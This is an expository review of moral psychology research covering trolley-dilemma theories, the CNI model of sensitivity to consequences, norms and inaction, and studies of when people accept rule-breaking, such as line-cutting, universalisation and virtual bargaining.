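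In later studies, people who said they would be upset to stab a fellow actor with a stage knife were more likely to reject sacrifices in moral dilemmas, even when the two tasks were two years apart. How upset they said they would be to see a footballer break a leg predicted their judgements only weakly, if at all.

Most people have never shot anyone, however, so they cannot have learned this aversion from their own punishments. Cushman answers that people also learn the values of acts from films, from watching others and from instruction. There is evidence that they do, but this answer makes the theory harder to test, because a researcher can nearly always suppose that someone once saw or heard that an act turned out badly.

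### Learning which strategy to trust

People may also learn from experience whether to follow rules or to weigh costs and benefits. *Disentangling Model-Based and Model-Free Moral Learning* (Tahmasebi, Maier and colleagues, 2025) describes someone who tells a friend that their outfit is out of style. Just then, the friend reads an unpleasant text message and looks upset. A model-free learner becomes less willing to be honest next time, whereas a model-based learner realises that the message probably caused the reaction.

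To separate the two kinds of learning, Tahmasebi and colleagues gave 130 people the same dilemma 125 times. A runaway wagon full of pathogens and explosives is approaching a junction, and the participant has to send it left or right. The left track leads to a reservoir. If the wagon explodes there, about 100 people will catch a disease that kills around 2% of those infected. The right track is closed because a colleague is working on it, and the railway's employees have a duty to obey closure signs. Going left follows the rules but puts more lives at risk. Both choices require action, so a preference for doing nothing cannot affect the results.

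An unreliable computer carried out the order 70% of the time and sent the wagon down the other track 30% of the time. The outcome on either track could then be good or bad. For instance, the wagon might not explode, or the colleague might escape. The chance of a good outcome on each track drifted between 25% and 75% during the experiment, so participants always had something to learn.

The computer's errors make it possible to distinguish the two kinds of learning. Suppose a participant chooses the reservoir, the computer sends the wagon to the closed track by mistake, and the colleague escapes. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose the reservoir again, because a good result followed that choice. A model-based learner becomes more likely to choose the closed track, having learned that it is safer than it seemed.

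When the computer had worked properly, participants repeated their choice 90.2% of the time after a good result and 87.0% after a bad one. When it had made an error, they repeated it 88.6% of the time after a good result and 88.7% after a bad one. Purely model-free learners would have responded to results the same way whether or not the computer had made an error, and purely model-based learners would have reversed their response after an error. The participants' behavior fell between these two patterns, and Tahmasebi and colleagues conclude that people used both kinds of learning.

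They also fitted a model to each participant's choices. The model took a weighted average of model-based and model-free values, as in the footbridge example above. The average weight on model-based values was 45%. About a quarter of participants relied very heavily on model-free learning (a model-based weight below 25%), and a tenth relied very heavily on model-based learning (a weight above 75%).

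But a single kind of learning could also produce these percentages. Someone who learned from results only when the computer had obeyed their order, and dismissed other results as malfunctions, would respond to results after correctly executed orders but not after errors, as participants did on average. The effects were also small, since people repeated their previous choice nearly nine times out of ten whatever happened.

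It is also possible that the participants were learning about the tracks rather than about moral strategies. Tahmasebi and colleagues acknowledge this, but think it is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because in earlier experiments by Maier and colleagues what participants learned carried over to other dilemmas and to real donations to charity. If they are right, the results complicate Cushman's theory. A person whose cost-benefit reasoning has often turned out well may come to rely on it out of habit, so model-free learning does not always favour rules.

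### One comparison of values

The model in *Moral judgments are value-based decisions driven by culturally stable valuations* has no separate process for rules. It uses values that Dale Cohen and colleagues collected by asking American students to rate people and things against a chimpanzee worth 1,000 points. A student who thought something was half as valuable as the chimpanzee would give it 500. Students rated the same item differently, and the model treats this variation as noise in a perception that everyone shares. The more the ratings of two items overlap, the harder it is to tell which is worth more.

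A person facing a dilemma makes many quick, noisy comparisons between the two options. Each comparison moves a running total towards one answer or the other, a process mathematicians call a random walk, and the person responds when the total reaches a boundary.

In a simplified version, the total starts at 0, each comparison moves it by one step, and the person answers at +5 or −5. If nine comparisons in ten favour the more valuable option, the decision takes about 6 steps and the person almost always chooses that option. If only six in ten do, it takes about 19 steps and the less valuable option wins 12% of the time. The model therefore predicts both choices and response times, including that close decisions will be slow and inconsistent even if emotion and reasoning never conflict.

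A person who is reluctant to intervene starts closer to the boundary for doing nothing. If six comparisons in ten favour acting, moving the starting point two steps towards that boundary lowers the chance that the person acts from 88% to 72%.

To test the model, researchers asked people whether they would save one person if another would be killed as a result. The choices involved 23 kinds of people, from terrorists to orphans. Americans' ratings of these people's value predicted the choices and response times of British and Chinese students well, once the model's starting point could differ between groups. This test is stricter than those of Holyoak and Powell's theory because the researchers measured the values before asking for the judgements.

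However, these dilemmas varied who would die but not how they would die. The model can explain why someone would save an orphan and let a terrorist die, but the switch and footbridge cases put the same people at risk, so the value placed on those people predicts the same judgement in both. To explain why people judge the two cases differently, the model would have to include either a different starting point for each case or a separate value for the act of pushing, and the researchers measured neither in advance.

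Quinlan and Cohen also criticise the way researchers infer mental processes from answers. If half the participants in an experiment accept a sacrifice, a dual-process theorist may conclude that half reasoned about consequences and half followed a rule. But they could all have been guessing, or using one process that often makes mistakes. Quinlan and Cohen say that such assumptions make the dual-process theory unfalsifiable. That is too strong, since Baron and Gürçay tested a clear prediction of one version and the prediction failed.

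### What would separate the accounts

Greene's theory, Cushman's theory and a single-process theory that gives acts a value of their own can all explain why people accept throwing the switch but not pushing the man. The evidence from brain damage also fits all three theories, because the damage could weaken an emotional response, a learned aversion or one input to a single comparison.

Cushman's theory and the single-process account are compatible, because the theory is about where values come from and the random walk is about how people compare them. Tahmasebi and colleagues' own model combines two kinds of learned value before making one choice. Even if a random walk fit people's choices perfectly, that would not show that all the values had the same source. There could also be more than two sources, since some researchers think people also imagine what everyone affected would agree to.

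One of Cushman's predictions would help to distinguish that theory from explanations based on physical force. The prediction is that people will think it worse to push someone off a bridge with the hands than with the buttocks, because using the hands is a much more typical way to hurt somebody. If bodily contact and force are what matter, the two should seem equally bad.

Experiments with time pressure could distinguish Greene's theory from the random walk. Under Greene's theory, if reasoning needs time, hurried people should give more rule-based answers to every dilemma that arouses a strong emotional response. In a random walk, hurried people settle for less evidence, so their answers become less consistent. In the simplified example, moving the boundaries from 5 steps to 2 raises the share of choices for the less valuable option from 12% to 31%. Hurried people without a bias towards inaction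 should therefore accept more of the sacrifices they would usually reject and fewer of those they would usually accept. Averaging over both kinds of dilemma could easily hide this, because the two changes would partly cancel out.

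## Measuring sensitivity to consequences, to rules and to inaction separately

Most of the experiments so far count how often people accept a sacrifice, and that count is hard to interpret. Someone who refuses to push the man off the footbridge may be respecting a rule against killing, may think five deaths are no worse than one, or may dislike intervening.

Accepting a sacrifice in a trolley dilemma can also have two explanations: caring more about saving lives or caring less about doing harm. People with more psychopathic traits accept more sacrifices, and Gawronski and Ng (2024), in *Beyond Trolleyology*, think the more likely reason is that they care less about doing harm.

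Changing the footbridge story helps separate these possibilities. Suppose the man is already falling, and his body will stop the trolley unless the bystander grabs his arm. Someone who respects a rule about protecting life, and so refused to push him, should now grab his arm. Someone who dislikes intervening will do nothing in either story. Someone who wants as many people as possible to survive will push him in the original story and let him fall in the new one.

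### Process dissociation

In 2013 Paul Conway and Bertram Gawronski borrowed a method from memory research, called process dissociation, to measure concern for consequences and respect for rules separately. They compared two kinds of dilemma. In incongruent dilemmas, such as the trolley cases, a harmful act would break a moral rule but do more good than harm. In congruent dilemmas, the harmful act would break a rule and also do more harm than good.

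In their model, a person answers according to the consequences with probability U (for "utilitarian"). Otherwise, the person rejects the act because it is harmful with probability D (for "deontological"). If neither happens, the person accepts it. This gives two equations:

P(reject, congruent) = U + (1 − U)D

P(reject, incongruent) = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the lower equation from the upper one leaves U, and dividing the lower one by (1 − U) gives D:

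U = P(reject, congruent) − P(reject, incongruent)

D = P(reject, incongruent) ÷ (1 − U)

Two people, Ann and Bob, could both reject 40% of the sacrifices in incongruent dilemmas, so they would score the same in a trolley experiment. But in congruent dilemmas, Ann might reject 90% of the harmful acts and Bob only 50%. Ann's U would then be 0.9 − 0.4 = 0.5, and her D would be 0.4 ÷ 0.5 = 0.8. Bob's U would be 0.1 and his D about 0.44, so he responds less than Ann to both consequences and rules.

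Process dissociation cannot separate respect for a rule from reluctance to act, because the harmful option always involves acting. Someone who never intervened in anything would have a D of 1.

### The CNI model

In 2017 Gawronski and colleagues added dilemmas in which a moral rule, or norm, requires people to act. Their CNI model gives separate scores for sensitivity to consequences (C), sensitivity to norms (N) and general preference for inaction (I). Participants usually judge 6 or 12 stories in four versions each. The researchers based the stories on real controversies, such as the 2014 debate over whether an American doctor with Ebola should return from Liberia for treatment.

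In one story, you direct a hospital in a developing country where a foreign student has caught a highly contagious virus. In two versions, the only medicine that can stop the virus from spreading would kill her, so a norm forbids you to give it. In the other two, she will die unless you send her home for treatment, so a norm requires this, even though taking her out of quarantine could spread the virus.

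The researchers vary whether each action does more good or harm by changing how dangerous the virus is. If it kills children and old people, giving the medicine does more good than harm and sending her home does more harm than good. If it only causes stomach cramps, the reverse is true.

The model is a tree with up to three steps. With probability C, the person decides by the consequences and acts only if acting would do more good than harm. Otherwise, the person decides by the norm with probability N and acts only if the norm requires it. A person who uses neither does nothing with probability I and acts with probability 1 − I.

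A person can therefore come to act by three routes, with probabilities C, (1 − C)N and (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I). The route through C leads to action only when the benefits are greater, and the route through N only when the norm requires the act. The last route leads to action in every version. Adding up the routes that apply gives the probability of acting, shown here with an example in which C = 0.3, N = 0.4 and I = 0.6:

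| The norm | Benefits of acting | Probability of acting | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| forbids the act | greater than costs | C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.468 |
| forbids the act | smaller than costs | (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.168 |
| requires the act | greater than costs | C + (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.748 |
| requires the act | smaller than costs | (1 − C)N + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − I) | 0.448 |

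A researcher calculates the scores from how often people act in each version. Better consequences raise the probability of acting by C, whatever the norm, so C is 0.468 − 0.168 = 0.3, or equally 0.748 − 0.448 = 0.3. Replacing a norm that forbids the act with one that requires it raises the probability by (1 − C)N, which is 0.28 here, so N is 0.28 ÷ 0.7 = 0.4. The remaining score comes from 0.168 = 0.7 × 0.6 × (1 − I), which makes I 0.6. An I above 0.5 means a preference for inaction, and an I below 0.5 means a preference for action.

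Because the model has four equations and only three unknowns, it can fail to fit the data. If better consequences changed people's answers more when the norm forbids the act than when it requires it, no values of C, N and I would fit exactly. Real answers always contain some noise, so researchers look for the values that fit best. To compare two groups, they check whether the fit becomes clearly worse when both groups must have the same value for C, N or I.

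### What researchers have found with the model

Gawronski and Ng reviewed 67 studies with 16,532 participants. On average, psychopathic traits correlated −0.45 with sensitivity to norms (N), −0.15 with sensitivity to consequences (C) and −0.16 with preference for inaction (I). People with these traits therefore seem to accept more sacrifices because they are less sensitive to norms and less reluctant to act, not because they care more about the greater good.

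The model may also explain why studies disagree about whether people are more willing to make a sacrifice than to approve of it. When people are asked whether they would act, rather than whether acting is acceptable, N is lower (a correlation of −0.15), I is higher (0.22) and C is about the same. In a trolley dilemma, these changes can cancel out. If N in the example fell from 0.4 to 0.3 and I rose from 0.6 to 0.66, the probability of acting would still be about 0.47.

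Another study gave 702 Polish participants the CNI dilemmas and the two classic trolley cases. Sensitivity to consequences (C) was more closely related to answers in the switch case, and sensitivity to moral norms (N) to answers in the footbridge case. Preference for inaction (I) was related only to answers in the footbridge case, where people with a stronger preference were less willing to push.

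Ng, Luke and Gawronski (2023), in *Thinking About Reasons for One's Choices Increases Sensitivity to Moral Norms*, told some participants to think of reasons to justify their answers and others to trust their gut reactions. Thinking of reasons raised N from 0.40 to 0.49 among 165 American online workers, and from 0.56 to 0.62 among 249 students.

A third experiment, with 503 British participants, added a group who took a moment to think about their gut reactions. N was 0.67 for those who thought of reasons, 0.61 for those who trusted their gut reactions and 0.59 for the new group. Thinking of reasons had no consistent effect on C or I. If the researchers had used only dilemmas like the trolley cases, they would have found no significant effect in any of the three experiments.

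Greene's dual-process theory links reasoning with consequences, so it does not predict that thinking of reasons will make people follow norms more. But the participants who thought of reasons also knew they would have to explain some of their answers later, while the others knew they would not. Those who thought of reasons may have followed norms more because a norm is easier to defend to a researcher. Across studies that measured reflection or tried to change it, more reflection went with slightly higher scores for both C (a correlation of 0.08) and N (0.12).

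In four experiments with 1,100 British participants, making outcomes uncertain lowered C but did not reliably change N or I. The uncertain versions of the stories said that outcomes "might" happen instead of "will" happen. Bennis, Medin and Bartels argued that rules are useful when consequences are hard to foresee. These participants did give consequences less weight when outcomes were uncertain, but they did not reliably give norms more weight.

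N also predicts some real behaviour. In two experiments, 543 Americans tried to predict 70 coin tosses and could lie about how many they got right, either to get a chance of a cash prize or to increase a donation to charity. People with higher N scores cheated less in both experiments. People with higher C scores were no more likely to cheat for charity, although someone who cared only about results might cheat to increase the donation.

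The I score is much less reliable than the C and N scores. When the same people took the test twice, a month apart, their two scores correlated at 0.81 for C and 0.84 for N, but only 0.41 for I.

### Whether the order of the steps matters

In the model's tree, norms affect the answer only when consequences have not already determined it. Gawronski and Ng acknowledge that this order is arbitrary. A different order fits the data equally well but can change the scores.

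If the model puts norms before consequences and the person in the example gives the same answers, N is the whole difference between the two kinds of norm, 0.28, and C is 0.3 ÷ 0.72, or about 0.42. I is still 0.6. So the same person seems to give more weight to norms in one version of the model and more to consequences in the other.

Jonathan Baron and Geoffrey Goodwin claimed in 2020 that changing the order of consequences and norms in the model could even reverse the results of studies. The model's developers replied that Baron and Goodwin had tested an entirely different model. When the developers put norms first and reanalysed the data from their own 2017 paper, all the original results held. This answers the objection well for comparisons between groups, such as people who thought of reasons and people who did not, but it does not help researchers tell whether someone cares more about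 rules or about consequences.

Liu and Liao's CAN algorithm avoids the problem by not using a tree. C is the average difference that better consequences make to the probability of acting, and N is the average difference that the norm makes. A, for "action", is the average probability of acting across all four versions. In the example, these scores are 0.30, 0.28 and 0.458. Gawronski and Ng say that the two methods almost always lead to the same conclusions, but that the CAN scores often correlate strongly with each other, so researchers have to control for the other two when they study one.

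### What the dilemmas measure

Baron and Goodwin also found that participants often disagreed with the researchers about the consequences and norms in particular dilemmas. If someone thinks sending the student home is safer, an answer that the model counts as ignoring consequences may be based on them.

Gawronski and colleagues replied that C and N describe patterns in people's answers, not their thoughts. A person can have a high N without thinking about a norm, as long as their answers conform to one. They also found that people's answers changed with the costs and benefits and with the norm, as intended, in every story except one about a kidnapping, which Gawronski and Ng say researchers should no longer use.

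This reply makes N harder to interpret. In every version of the hospital story, the answer that follows the norm keeps the student alive. Someone who had no moral rules but cared much more about the student than about people they had never met would get a high N. In four American studies, people who reported more concern for others' suffering did have higher N scores. So N may partly measure sympathy for the person whose life most obviously depends on the choice.

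Baron and Goodwin also objected that, in some of the versions where a norm requires action, the participant has to stop a colleague or superior from doing something harmful and could hold back for fear of causing offence or facing retaliation. Gawronski and Ng say, however, that most of the dilemmas do not involve stopping anyone else from doing harm.

### Answers that go against both consequences and norms

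In two of the four versions, consequences and norms favour the same choice, but some people still choose the other one. For example, they would give the student a lethal medicine to prevent stomach cramps, or leave her to die because moving her might spread the cramps. Baron and Goodwin call these "perverse responses".

The score for I depends entirely on answers that go against both consequences and norms. The person in the example acts 16.8% of the time when both favour not acting, and fails to act 25.2% of the time when both favour acting. I is the second figure divided by the sum of the two, or 0.252 ÷ (0.252 + 0.168) = 0.6. Most people give few such answers, which may be one reason why I is so unstable.

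Gawronski and Ng object to calling these answers "perverse" because the word puts scientists' moral opinions above those of participants. They add that the answers can have understandable causes, such as omission bias. But they accept that the model cannot reliably estimate I for someone who never gives such answers.

Some of these answers are probably mistakes, though. The American online workers in Ng and colleagues' first experiment accepted about a quarter of the acts that broke a norm and would do more harm than good. The students in the second experiment accepted between 10% and 15%. Someone who answers at random scores 0 on C and N and 0.5 on I, so a difference in attention between two groups can look like a difference in morals.

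Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer (2026), in *Norm conflicts and morality*, found evidence of such mistakes. When consequences and norms both favoured acting, most of the failures to act came from a minority of participants who seemed to have mixed up the two answer options. These participants had lower C and N scores but did not score higher for psychopathy, so these mistakes probably do not explain why people with psychopathic traits have low scores.

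### People who feel torn

The CNI model uses the same C and N for all four versions. But people may respond more strongly to a norm against killing than to one that requires saving a life. Gawronski and Ng reply that I captures any such difference. Suppose N is 0.5 for prohibitions and 0.3 for requirements, while C is 0.3 and I is 0.6. The model will fit the answers perfectly but estimate a single N of 0.38 and an I of 0.68. A high I can therefore mean either that someone dislikes acting or that they take prohibitions more seriously than requirements, and a good fit does not show which is true.

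To estimate separate scores, Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer let participants skip dilemmas when they were undecided. Sensitivity to norms (N) was higher for requirements than for prohibitions, the opposite of what most researchers would expect. Gawronski and Ng suspect that the skip option caused this result. They also point out that 74% of the skips came from dilemmas in which consequences and norms conflicted, so the method loses many of the most informative answers.

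Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer explain the result differently. In the dilemmas they wrote for their 2026 paper, an assistant has already arranged the harmful act, and the participant must decide whether to cancel it. They suggest that people resent an assistant who plans a killing on their behalf. If so, the result is little evidence of whether people generally feel a stronger duty to save lives than to avoid taking them.

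Their new conflict model uses the skipped answers to study people who feel torn. When consequences and norms favour different choices, a person notices the conflict with probability Con. The person then resolves it with probability Res, choosing the better consequences with probability C ÷ (C + N) and the norm otherwise. If the person cannot resolve it, they skip. A person who notices no conflict goes through the steps of the CNI model, but may also skip, with probability S, if neither consequences nor norms settle the answer. When the norm forbids the act and its benefits are greater than its costs:

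P(act) = Con × Res × C ÷ (C + N) + (1 − Con) × [C + (1 − C)(1 − N)(1 − S)(1 − I)]

P(skip) = Con × (1 − Res) + (1 − Con)(1 − C)(1 − N)S

If the same person as before has a Con of 0.5, a Res of 0.8 and an S of 0.1, they act 40% of the time and skip 12% of the time. When consequences and norms agree, they skip only 4% of the time.

In an experiment, 1,013 people felt more torn when consequences and norms conflicted. Half of them read that people usually skip at most 10% of such decisions, and they skipped 2% of the conflicting dilemmas. The other half read that people usually skip at least 25%, and they skipped 13%. As Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer had predicted, the higher figure lowered Res but did not reliably change Con. However, Con correlated only modestly with how much more torn people felt in conflicting dilemmas (0.13 and 0.34 in the two groups), so it is not yet a good measure of that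 feeling.

Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer tested whether the skip option caused the CNI model's problems by giving 605 people the dilemmas either with or without it. The model fitted the answers poorly even without the option. But these dilemmas were Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer's own, and the model has usually fitted answers to the original ones well. Its developers could also reply that they never meant it to describe what goes on in people's minds, so it does not need a step for feeling torn.

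Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer also used their model to study the doctrine of double effect. They asked 787 people to judge a dispute between two fictional participants, one who accepted the sacrifices and one who rejected them. About 54% consistently sided with the one who rejected them and 22% with the one who accepted them. Another 10% followed the doctrine, accepting a death as a side effect but not as a means. The remaining 14% favoured neither side consistently but stood out for thinking that people have a duty to make sacrifices for distant strangers.

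Whether the death was a means or a side effect changed the C and N scores in all four groups, including people who had rejected the distinction when they judged the dispute. But the stories also differed in how certain the death was, since the victim "will die" when the death is a means and will "highly likely die" when it is a side effect. Skovgaard-Olsen and Klauer calculate that this uncertainty lowers the expected number of deaths by at most 0.1. They think this is too little to explain why some people accepted one sacrifice and rejected the other, but they did not test the two differences separately.

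## When people judge that a rule may be broken

The CNI model measures how strongly people respond to a norm, but it does not explain how they recognise exceptions to it. Everyday rules have many exceptions. For example, people generally agree that you should wait your turn in line, but most would let a deli customer who dropped their soup spoon go straight to the cashier to get a new one.

### Cutting in line

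In a study first released in 2022, Awad, Levine and colleagues (2024), in *When is it acceptable to break the rules?*, asked 301 online participants about 25 reasons for cutting in line. Each participant imagined a line at a deli, a bathroom or airport security, and said whether it would be OK for various people to go first. These are approximate results for 12 of the reasons:

| Place | Reason for cutting | Said it was OK |
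|---|---|---|
| Deli | is diabetic and urgently needs sugar | 89% |
| Deli | has come to repair the oven and has questions about it | 88% |
| Deli | dropped a spoon and needs another | 85% |
| Deli | wants a refill of tap water | 56% |
| Deli | is extremely hungry after a 24-hour medical fast | 31% |
| Deli | has questions about a catering order for next week | 31% |
| Deli | wants to buy another soda | 31% |
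| Deli | wants to order a sandwich | 21% |
| Bathroom | is about to vomit | 86% |
| Bathroom | only needs to wash their hands | 46% |
| Airport | has a flight in 20 minutes | 59% |
| Airport | has a flight in three hours | 19% |

A slightly more complicated rule, which lets people cut if they don't want the main thing the line is for, would explain the spoon case but not some other judgements. The oven technician and the catering customer both want only to ask questions, yet participants were far more willing to let the technician go first. The diabetic customer does want to buy food, and nearly everyone would let that customer cut.

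Participants also rated how much better or worse off cutting would leave the person who cut, the people at the front, middle and back of the line, and everyone waiting. They then answered a question about what would happen if everybody in the same situation cut in line. Participants found cutting less acceptable the worse they thought it would be for the people waiting, but their judgements correlated most strongly with their answers about everybody cutting.

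How much the person cutting would gain made no reliable difference, and Awad and colleagues concluded that participants generally thought only about how much others would lose. But their test compared people who had read the same scenario, so it could easily miss the effect of a need that all of them recognised. Participants were three times as likely to let someone cut if their flight left in 20 minutes as if it left in three hours, even though the more urgent traveller would delay the line no more than the other. One possible reason is the traveller's need. Another is that few people in a security line are about to miss a flight, so letting all of them cut would not delay the others for long.

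The researchers then built a model to predict each participant's answers from how that participant rated a scenario's effects. Each rating counts as a vote for "OK" or "not OK", depending on how most people with similar ratings judged that scenario. The majority wins, and the place breaks ties. The model correctly predicted 78.7% of the answers that the researchers had not used to build it. XGBoost, a general-purpose machine-learning method that uses no psychological theory, did equally well.

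Most of this accuracy comes from knowing the scenario. Based on the published answers, guessing the majority view of each scenario would be right about 72% of the time, so a participant's own ratings add about seven percentage points. This improvement is hard to interpret, because people who already disapprove of cutting may rate its effects as worse for that reason. Half the participants gave their ratings before judging, and this did not change their judgements. Awad and colleagues suggest that people had already thought about the effects without being asked, but the result would be the same if the ratings had played no part in the judgements.

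### Imagining that everyone broke the rule

People universalise when they judge an act by asking what would happen if everyone felt free to do it. One person who stays at home on election day almost never changes the result, but democracy might collapse if everyone felt free to do the same. This is different from asking what would happen if everyone actually did it. Things would go badly if everyone became a dentist, but becoming one is not wrong, because most people who are free to become dentists don't want to.

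In earlier experiments on universalisation, researchers told participants what would happen, for example that the fish in a lake would die out if seven villagers used a new kind of hook. In *When it is not out of line to get out of line*, Kwon, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2023) studied whether people work out such results for themselves. They made videos of a computer game in which eight characters line up to collect water and carry it back to their buckets. In each video, one character leaves the line and heads straight for the water. The videos used 39 maps, which differed in where the water was and how easily the characters could reach it.

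To calculate what would happen if everyone felt free to leave, the researchers simulated all eight characters heading for the water at once. At each step, a character plans the shortest route as if the others were fixed obstacles. It then chooses its next move with a probability proportional to

exp(−length of the best route starting with that move ÷ T)

where T controls how random the choice is. The researchers set T at 0.0001, so characters almost always took the shortest route but did not block each other for ever.

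They then compared the time all the characters took with the time they would have taken in line:

welfare change = (total time in line − total time after leaving) ÷ time the last character takes in line

Dividing by the last character's time makes large and small maps comparable. When only one character leaves, this formula gives the actual effect on everyone's welfare. When all eight leave, the average over five simulations gives the universalisability score.

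Suppose the eight characters need 240 steps in total if they all stay in line, and the last one needs 40. If one character leaves the line, the total falls to 232, so the welfare change is (240 − 232) ÷ 40 = 0.2, a small improvement. If all eight leave, they get in each other's way and the total rises to 400, so the universalisability score is (240 − 400) ÷ 40 = −4. In this example, one character leaving the line helps only because the others stay in it.

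One group of 50 people watched the videos and estimated how much better or worse off everyone would be if all the characters felt free to leave. Their estimates correlated with the simulated scores at 0.84. Another 49 people rated how acceptable it was for the one character to leave, from −50 to 50. Kwon and colleagues predicted the average ratings with this equation:

rating = 4.33 + 4.12 × universalisability + 41.99 × welfare change + terms for places lost, time lost and inequality

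In the invented example, universalisability lowers the predicted rating by about 16 points and the welfare change raises it by about 8. One of the real maps had a similar pattern. Its only well lay at the end of a narrow path, which the characters entered two at a time. One character slipped in early. This improved total welfare, made the finishing times more equal and did little harm to anyone, but participants still thought it was wrong. None of the 49 participants condemned every character who left a line, so they weren't applying a fixed rule either.

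The equation explains 79% of the variation in the ratings (a correlation of 0.89), compared with 70% (0.84) without universalisability. The researchers fitted and tested it on the same 39 maps, so it would probably do somewhat worse on new ones. The equation also predicts higher ratings when leaving the line widens the gap between the first and last people to finish, which hardly anyone would defend as a moral principle. The measures overlap, so their individual weights are a poor guide to how much people cared about each measure.

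The human estimates also have a problem. On the same map, people's estimates of what would happen if everyone left varied with how well things went for the one character they saw leave. Some people may have been judging mostly by what actually happened.

Awad and colleagues treat universalisation as a way to find out what people could agree to, because someone who breaks a rule that everyone could safely break is not claiming a special privilege. But the score that best predicted ratings was the total time everyone would save or lose, which a rule utilitarian would calculate without considering agreement.

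### What the other person would agree to

If you are hungry, you might take a granola bar from a co-worker's desk because you are sure she would say yes. This is an example of virtual bargaining, in which people judge an act by imagining what those affected would agree to if they could negotiate. The psychologist Sydney Levine (not Emma Levine, who studied lying) also worked on both queue studies. She tested virtual bargaining with a strange story about a man called Hank.

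In Levine, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2024), *When rules are over-ruled*, a rich stranger wants Hank to damage his neighbour's property, for example by painting the house blue, cutting down a tree or demolishing the house. The researchers chose an unlikely story so that participants could not rely on a ready-made answer. Each of 360 participants judged ten kinds of damage. Some read that the stranger offered Hank between $100 and $1 million, and others that he threatened to kill Hank's son if Hank refused. A separate group of 100 people said how much money they would want before letting someone do the same things to their own property.

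Participants were more willing to let Hank accept when the stranger offered more money, and less willing when the damage was the kind people would want more compensation for. The size of the offer would not matter if participants followed a fixed rule against touching other people's property, but it would if they simply added up welfare, because a million dollars is worth far more than a coat of paint.

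To distinguish bargaining from adding up welfare, the researchers asked how much Hank should pay the neighbour if he took the money. Many participants said half of it. Others named amounts that rose with the damage, as long as the stranger had offered enough to cover it. When the offer was too small, many said Hank should hand over all the money.

If only total welfare mattered, and a dollar were worth the same to everyone, Hank could keep all the money. But money is worth less to people who already have a lot, so if the neighbours were about equally rich, maximising total welfare would require Hank to split the money evenly, however small the damage. Neither calculation explains why many participants matched the payment to the damage. Negotiation could explain both these payments and even splits, since the neighbour might settle for the cost of the damage or hold out for half.

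In a second experiment, Hank could earn $1 million by painting the house of a stranger, Steve, whom he had no way of contacting. Hank had also read about another stranger, Carol, whose house someone had repainted by mistake. Of 163 participants, 42% said that Hank should accept and pay only Steve, and another 42% said he should refuse. About 10% would have him pay both, 4% would let him keep all the money, and only 2% would have him give it to charity. Nobody would have him pay only Carol. Participants trying to do the most good would probably have chosen the charity. If they had only felt sorry for people whose houses were the wrong colour, they would have treated Steve and Carol alike.

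But participants may not have imagined a negotiation. An ordinary rule that you should pay for damage you cause also explains why Hank owes Steve money and Carol nothing, and a habit of sharing windfalls could explain the even splits. Levine and colleagues also mention that people might see the payment as a way to avoid angering the owner.

Their last two experiments are harder to explain with a general rule about damage. Some participants read that the neighbour was reasonable and would probably agree to have the house painted. Others read that he was unreasonable, very protective of his house and likely to refuse even if he would be better off. Fewer people in the second group said that Hank should paint the house and share the money. The difference was uncertain among the first 145 participants but clear among the 582 in the repeat experiment. Part of it may come from concern about the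 neighbour's feelings, because a man who is very protective of his house would probably also be more upset to find it blue.

In the first experiment, 59.7% of participants rejected everything the stranger asked of Hank. They may treat property as a protected value, but each of them saw only one offer. Someone who refused all ten kinds of damage for $1,000 might still have accepted some of them for $1 million. Most of those who read about the threat to Hank's son thought he could damage the property to save him. Others who said no may have imagined a negotiation and decided that the neighbour would be furious whatever Hank paid. Levine and colleagues suggest telling such people that the neighbour would be happy with the money. If they were following a strict rule, they should still say no.

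### Rules and calculations as shortcuts to agreement

*Resource-rational contractualism* (Levine, Chater and colleagues, 2024) develops these ideas into a general theory. Contractualist philosophers hold that what is right depends on what the people affected would, or reasonably could, agree to. The psychological theory is that people often aim at such agreements when they make moral judgements, but because negotiating everything would take too much time and effort, they use shortcuts that usually give about the same answer as negotiating would. "Resource-rational" means that they balance the accuracy of a method against the effort it takes.

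Agreement and total welfare can recommend different things. Suppose two people have to divide ten tokens, each worth $1 to Ana and $2 to Ben. Giving Ben all ten produces the largest total, $20, but Ana has no reason to agree. The mathematician John Nash proposed that rational bargainers would maximise the product of their gains instead. If Ana gets x tokens, the product is

x × 2(10 − x)

which is 48 when she gets four, 50 when she gets five and 48 again when she gets six. They should therefore take five each, although their total gain is only $15.

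According to Levine and colleagues, people can save effort by imagining a negotiation instead of holding one, or by relying on an existing agreement. They can also agree on something more general than a single act. Two friends might reach a mostly unspoken understanding of how much each should care about the other's interests. Either can then decide whether to do a favour by weighing costs and benefits. A group can also agree on a rule, such as taking turns, which its members then follow without calculating anything.

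People therefore imagine negotiating about one act in virtual bargaining and about a rule in universalisation. Weighing outcomes and following rules take even less effort, because people apply agreements they have already made or learned from others.

Greene and Baron also see moral rules as shortcuts, but to the greatest total good rather than to what people would agree to. In an example from W. D. Ross, breaking a promise would do slightly more good for someone else than keeping it would do for the person who received it. Maximising total welfare would then mean breaking the promise. The recipient would hardly agree to that, so a rule that approximates agreement would require keeping it.

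The theory may also explain why the same person's welfare can count for more in one place than in another. A kindergarten teacher gives far more weight to the children's needs at school than during a holiday with elderly parents. This is puzzling if the teacher is trying to do the most good overall, but less so if taking the job meant agreeing to look after the children during school hours.

Levine and colleagues do not claim that their account explains all of morality. Some people condemn acts that harm nobody, such as eating certain foods, and parents feel a duty to their children that probably does not come from bargaining. Exploitation is harder to explain. A worker with no alternative may accept terrible pay because it is better than nothing. Nash's solution favours the employer, who can more easily do without a deal, but many people still think the employer is doing something wrong.

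### When more is at stake

If people balance accuracy against effort, they should think harder when a mistake would be more serious, when the situation is unusual and existing rules are less likely to suit it, and when they expect to gain from changing the rules. Early in the COVID pandemic, many people followed broad rules such as staying away from everyone. Later they worked out exceptions, such as meeting a small, fixed group of friends.

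*Resource-rational moral judgment* (Wu, Ren and colleagues, 2024) tested the prediction about stakes with two dilemmas. As the stakes rose, more people gave up a general rule for a more demanding way of deciding.

A related study, *Resource‐Rational Virtual Bargaining for Moral Judgment*, used a case that participants could judge either by a simple rule or by imagining what two people would agree to. About a third followed the rule when the stakes were low and imagined an agreement when they were high. Another third always followed the rule, and the rest always imagined an agreement. So the theory's prediction about switching fits only about a third of the participants, although the others might have switched at stakes higher or lower than those in the study.

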